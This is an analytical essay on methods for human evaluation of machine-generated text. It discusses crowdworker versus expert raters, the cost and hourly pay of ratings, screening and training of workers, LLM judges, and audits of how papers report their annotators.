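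The readers' reasons suggest that the groups were looking for different things. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly wrote about flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. When the researchers later told 21 of the writers which of their preferred excerpts came from AI, many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing.

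Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division across five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 raters. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, variety of topics and changes in sentiment. For each rater, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person would score higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. They then used these features to sort the raters into two clusters. Most lay readers, including the Mechanical Turk workers in one dataset, fell into a cluster for which readability and sentence complexity mattered most. Most critics and professional writers fell into the other, for which themes, rhetorical variety and sentiment mattered more. The literature students who rated *A Confederacy of Models* were spread across both.

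This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the critics and the lay readers judged different stories on different scales. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small model, and favoured the AI versions 58% of the time. One group of experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and favoured the AI versions 2% of the time. Some of the difference between the clusters could therefore come from the texts. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not causal and that they divided readers into experts and non-experts only approximately.

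### Human text is no longer a check on raters

Karpinska and colleagues could treat ratings as unreliable if they didn't favor the human stories, because GPT-2's stories were plainly worse. Researchers can no longer assume in general that human writing is better. A study that made this assumption about the fine-tuned excerpts would have to reject the judgment of its MFA readers, who took part because of their skill. It would also attribute the general readers' preference for prompted AI text to inattention, when it may be a matter of taste.

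The human text also varies widely between studies. The opening of a Reddit user's story is much easier to match than an excerpt that an MFA writer wrote with no time limit. A better check would use texts with a known fault, regardless of who wrote them. Careful raters should give a lower relevance score to a story paired with the wrong prompt, and a lower coherence score to a story with its sentences shuffled. Such checks can detect careless rating, but they cannot settle whether an expert's taste should count for more than a general reader's.

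### Spotting AI text and judging its quality

A rater can also be good at recognising AI text without being a good judge of writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to decide whether a person or an AI model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing or editing was wrong about one article. On the first 60 articles, four people without that experience did little better than chance. They included a writer and an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author, so skill with language was not enough to recognise AI text.

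Frequent use did not guarantee accuracy either. Russell and colleagues tested ten experienced users, and only four scored well enough to join the one person who had excelled in the pilot. The near-perfect result therefore comes from five people selected for accuracy, although they judged 240 of the 300 articles after being selected. One of the five was much less reliable individually and missed all 30 AI articles in the last batch, which a model wrote under instructions to sound human.

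These results don't show that the five teachers are better judges of a story's coherence or appeal. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons but correctly identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 guesses, so they could prefer the human version without knowing which one it was.

Raters' judgements of a text's quality and of who wrote it can still influence each other. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers tended to prefer whichever translation they believed to be human. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the more confidently detection software classified a prompted AI excerpt as AI-written, the less likely MFA readers were to choose it. This pattern was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the software's confidence and readers' choices.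 An expert's low score may therefore reflect faults in the writing, a suspicion about who wrote it, or both. Asking raters to guess the source after scoring would help to separate these explanations.

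## What the paper recommended and what researchers did

Karpinska and colleagues advise researchers to use expert raters, such as linguists or language teachers, whenever they can. For studies that have to use Mechanical Turk, they recommend showing the machine's text beside a human reference, along with four other controls:

- removing workers who are too fast, judged by their true working time
- limiting how many items one worker can rate
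- testing workers' English before the task
- giving workers training HITs so that they can settle on a scale

The side-by-side run directly tested the first of these measures, and the time filter changed some of the scores from Day 2. No experiment tested a cap, a language test or training HITs. The main evidence for training is the teachers' comment that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale.

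A cap on ratings per worker would stop a few people from supplying half the scores, but a cap below 20 might work against calibration by cutting workers off just as they were getting used to the task. With a cap of 20, the 600 ratings in one run would need at least 30 workers. If 30 workers each rated ten practice stories first, at the same fee per story, total pay would rise by half.

### What the ratings cost

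Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk total includes $120 in pay and another $24, which matches a 20% platform fee. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that experts are not much more expensive. That is fair for the first group, which cost 30% more than Mechanical Turk, but it understates the difference for the Upwork teachers, who cost 82% more.

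However, the ratings in these totals are not all equally useful. If the time filter removes 42% of the workers' ratings, the remaining 348 of 600 cost about $0.41 each. The first teachers' ratings cost $0.31 each and the Upwork teachers' cost $0.44, so most of Mechanical Turk's price advantage disappears.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer report that workers earned at least $14 an hour, assuming 50 to 55 seconds per HIT. The table shows hourly pay at $0.20 per story for different working speeds.

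| Time per story | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 13 seconds (the median for one fast worker) | $55.38 |
| 50 seconds | $14.40 |
| 55 seconds | $13.09 |
| 69.8 seconds (teachers' mean for human stories) | $10.32 |
| 87.3 seconds (teachers' mean for GPT-2's stories) | $8.25 |

A worker who read as slowly as the teachers would therefore have earned well below $14 an hour. The workers' own mean times, 135.3 and 91.5 seconds, work out to only about $5 and $8 an hour, yet the paper reports they earned substantially more than $14 on average. Long pauses between submissions could explain the discrepancy.

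The teachers' hourly pay is also uncertain. The paper gives an average of around $20 for experts, but at the mean times it reports, 400 stories take about 8.7 hours, so the first teachers' $125 comes to about $14 an hour. The Upwork teachers' $175 would come to about $20 an hour if they worked at the same speed.

At the teachers' reading speed, $14 an hour comes to about $0.27 per human-written story. With the platform fee, 600 ratings would cost about $195, slightly more than the first group of teachers cost. Mechanical Turk was cheaper partly because the price per story was based on fast reading.

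### Poor workers or poor terms?

Workers had a reason to rush. One who spent 13 seconds on a story earned more than five times as much per hour as one who read at the teachers' pace, and requesters seldom rejected work. Capable people could produce careless ratings under these conditions. Karpinska and colleagues never varied the pay, so their data can't show how much the ratings would have improved under better terms.

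Better pay did not ensure careful work in a later study on Prolific. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) ran three pilots, then asked 124 native English speakers to mark errors in short, machine-written descriptions of hotels' best features. Everyone earned £8 an hour, and those who passed two attention checks earned a bonus that raised this to £12.60, the UK living wage. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River.

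The size of the job may have mattered too. In an earlier, simpler task on the same kind of text, 30 people said which type of error, if any, each description contained. After Schmidtová and colleagues removed everyone who failed the task's only attention check, about two thirds of the judgements remained, or 19 to 22 per description. One check is easier to pass than two, so the comparison is rough. In the harder task, workers made more false reports when the source text was longer, apparently because they marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly.

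Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long inputs with potentially subjective judgements. The stories in the 2021 study were short, but rating them was at least as subjective.

### Screening workers

Another option is to search for the few workers who do the job well. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues did this on Mechanical Turk to find workers who could evaluate summaries. They admitted 200 workers in the US with more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six criteria, such as grammar and faithfulness to the source, and then judged three summaries. The task included an attention check, an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers failed. Only 26 both passed the check and made at most one mistake. Of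 these, 12 then finished ten longer HITs.

The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 per worker found. It was cheap partly because the first stage paid $1, which Zhang and colleagues list as $2 an hour. Most workers who completed that stage did not reach the better-paid ones.

Screening greatly improved agreement. Eight of the 12 workers completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, and reached an alpha of 0.534. A group of 276 unscreened workers reached 0.080 on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also filtered the unscreened group, keeping only workers who had spent longer than the expected reading time and finished at least three HITs. This left 25 people, and agreement hardly changed. A time filter can remove people who didn't read the text, but those who remain may still use the scale in different ways.

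Agreement among workers does not show that they are right. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues had hoped for a higher correlation and suggest adding a test of correctness. The final stage of their screening tested persistence more than skill, since everyone who finished the ten HITs stayed in the pool. One of the 12 workers had submitted most of the HITs faster than a typical person could read the articles.

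### Training workers

Karpinska and colleagues cite an earlier study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), which tested brief training for Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. Without training, workers were right 50% of the time when the machine was GPT-3, the same as guessing.

Detailed instructions raised accuracy to 52%, and three practice comparisons between a human and a machine text raised it to 53%. Three practice texts with the correct answers and explanations raised it to 55%. Only the last improvement was statistically significant overall, and it was not significant for stories, news articles or recipes separately. Accuracy rose most for stories, from 48% to 57%.

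Training did change what workers looked at. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about the text's content, rather than its form or what machines can do, rose from 25% to 50%. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend training with examples, despite the small gain in accuracy.

These results are weak evidence on whether training HITs would improve quality ratings. Recognising a machine's writing is a different skill from judging coherence, and three examples are far fewer than the 10 to 20 stories the teachers said they needed. A direct test would be to give workers that many practice stories and check whether their later scores came closer to the teachers'.

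### Language models in place of the crowd

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, repeated the 2021 design with language models as raters (now usually called LLM judges). They generated new GPT-2 stories in the same way and asked essentially the same four questions. For the human ratings, they hired three certified English teachers on Upwork because the 2021 paper had shown Mechanical Turk results to be questionable.

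The models received the same instructions and stories as the teachers. The table shows the mean scores for cohesiveness, their name for coherence.

| Rater | Human stories | GPT-2's stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.29 | 3.19 | 1.10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 0.00 |
| T0 | 2.98 | 3.02 | −0.04 |

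ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, both OpenAI models from 2022, rated the human stories significantly higher than GPT-2's on all four attributes. The two weaker models showed no clear preference. Chiang and Lee conclude that text-davinci-003 gave more convincing results than Mechanical Turk workers. But the gap between its scores for human and GPT-2 stories was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.29 gap between the Day 1 workers' scores for human stories and other workers' scores for GPT-2's.

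The model's scores varied less than the workers', with a standard deviation of under half a point compared with about one point, so the same gap stood out more clearly. But the model's three scores for each story came from asking it the same question three times, so they measure its consistency and cannot replace the opinions of three people.

Similar averages also don't mean that a model and the teachers liked the same stories. Chiang and Lee measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau between text-davinci-003's scores and the teachers' average scores ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. For cohesiveness, it was 0.18 for human stories and 0.14 for GPT-2's.

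Pairs of teachers agreed about as weakly, with averages from 0.09 to 0.41. The comparison slightly favours the model, because an average of three teachers' scores is less noisy than one teacher's score. Even so, on cohesiveness, the teachers' scores agreed more with each other (0.26) than with the model's (0.18).

The study also helps settle a doubt about the 2021 teachers, who had always rated the human stories first. Chiang and Lee had their teachers rate GPT-2's stories first, then hired three more teachers to rate all 400 stories in random order. The gap in cohesiveness was 1.10 when GPT-2's stories came first and 0.86 when the order was random, so the order probably did not create the teachers' preference for human stories.

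Models appealed to researchers because they were cheaper. Each teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, while text-davinci-003 rated them for less than $5. A model can also judge each story separately, so its standards don't shift as it reads more. Chiang and Lee recommended using models for quick checks during development and having people evaluate a system before its release.

### The case for and against LLM judges

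All the models in that study are now obsolete, and later ones have done well on some judging tasks. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's scores on the 50 questions about shared information correlated at 0.83 with the experts' scores, while no group of crowdworkers exceeded 0.10. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details about human raters from research papers. It matched the agreed answers in 79.9% of cases, while two people working independently matched each other in 79.2%.

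Schmidtová and colleagues found LLM judges unreliable at finding errors in hotel descriptions, even though a careful reader can check the answers against a document, as in the two tasks above. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini missed most of them. Gemma 3, an open model, came closest to the human distribution of errors but missed many claims that the source did not support.

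That comparison is less damaging to the models than it sounds, because the human annotations were poor too. When the experts who knew the product checked 60 of the errors that people had marked, 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues write that no model matched the agreement between human groups, but by their figures, GPT-4o agreed with one group on the shorter descriptions about as well as the other human group did.

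A researcher who uses a model to judge stories also has to choose which readers it should agree with. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative writers and general readers disagreed about the same excerpts, so no judge could have agreed with both groups. The researcher then has to test the model against the chosen readers, on texts as good as the ones it will judge.

Researchers are already relying on LLM judges. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined papers on long-form text generation from the main computational linguistics conferences. Half of the 284 papers they read in full used LLM judges. A fifth of those papers used the judges to rate some qualities that no person had rated.

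By their automated count, the number of long-form papers that included human evaluation rose from 573 in 2024 to 872 in 2025, but the share fell from 66% to 43% because the total number of long-form papers more than doubled. Some researchers now use human raters mainly to check an LLM judge. This makes the quality of human ratings more important, because an LLM judge tested against careless raters may look good for agreeing with their mistakes.

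Crowdworkers have also started using language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of their text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Workers have more reason to use a model to write a summary than to click on a score, so the figure may not apply to rating tasks. But if workers do use a model to rate text, the researcher pays for human judgement and gets a model's instead, without knowing which model the worker used or how they prompted it.

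### Reporting since 2021

Two audits from June 2026 examined how well papers describe their raters. In one, Mei and colleagues found that 29% of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 reported pay, and 77% reported the number of annotators. In the 2021 survey, 10 of 45 papers (22%) reported pay, and 31 (69%) reported the number of raters per item.

This is weak evidence of improvement. With only 45 papers, a random sample could easily give 22% when the true share was 29%. The samples also differ, since every paper in the 2021 survey used Mechanical Turk, while many of the later ones used students, experts or the researchers themselves, who may have worked without pay. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details and gave credit for any information, however incomplete, but more than half of the papers still reported seven or fewer.

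Kunilovskaya and colleagues show change over time better, because they applied one method to 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. This score rose steadily until 2021 and made a small jump in 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for responsible research. It then rose more slowly. They found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement.

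Tasks that evaluated a model's output scored consistently lower than tasks that created a dataset. The flattening after 2022 appeared in both groups, so the growing number of model evaluations can't fully explain it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so papers across the field may report less than those in their sample.

The practices that Karpinska and colleagues recommended remain uncommon, or at least seldom reported. In the larger audit, papers mentioned training annotators for 18.7% of the tasks. In the smaller audit, 6% of papers described filtering the data, for example with attention checks. Filtering matters less when the annotators are experts, and half of the papers that gave any background on their annotators described them as domain experts.

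### Tracing the paper's influence

The paper most clearly influenced Chiang and Lee, who followed it in their choice of raters and in keeping the human and GPT-2 stories separate in their main experiment. Zhang and colleagues cite it more briefly, for the point that workers need clear standards.

Other studies reached similar conclusions independently. Schmidtová and colleagues came to oppose using crowdworkers after their own annotation campaign went badly. Neither they nor Mei and colleagues cite the 2021 paper.

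Reporting was already improving by 2018, three years before the paper appeared, so the paper cannot have caused most of the improvement. Any effect on later papers is hard to isolate, because the 2022 checklist followed within a year and drew on one that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had introduced in 2021. The low price of LLM judges is an obvious reason for their growing use. The paper recommended human experts and never proposed LLM judges.
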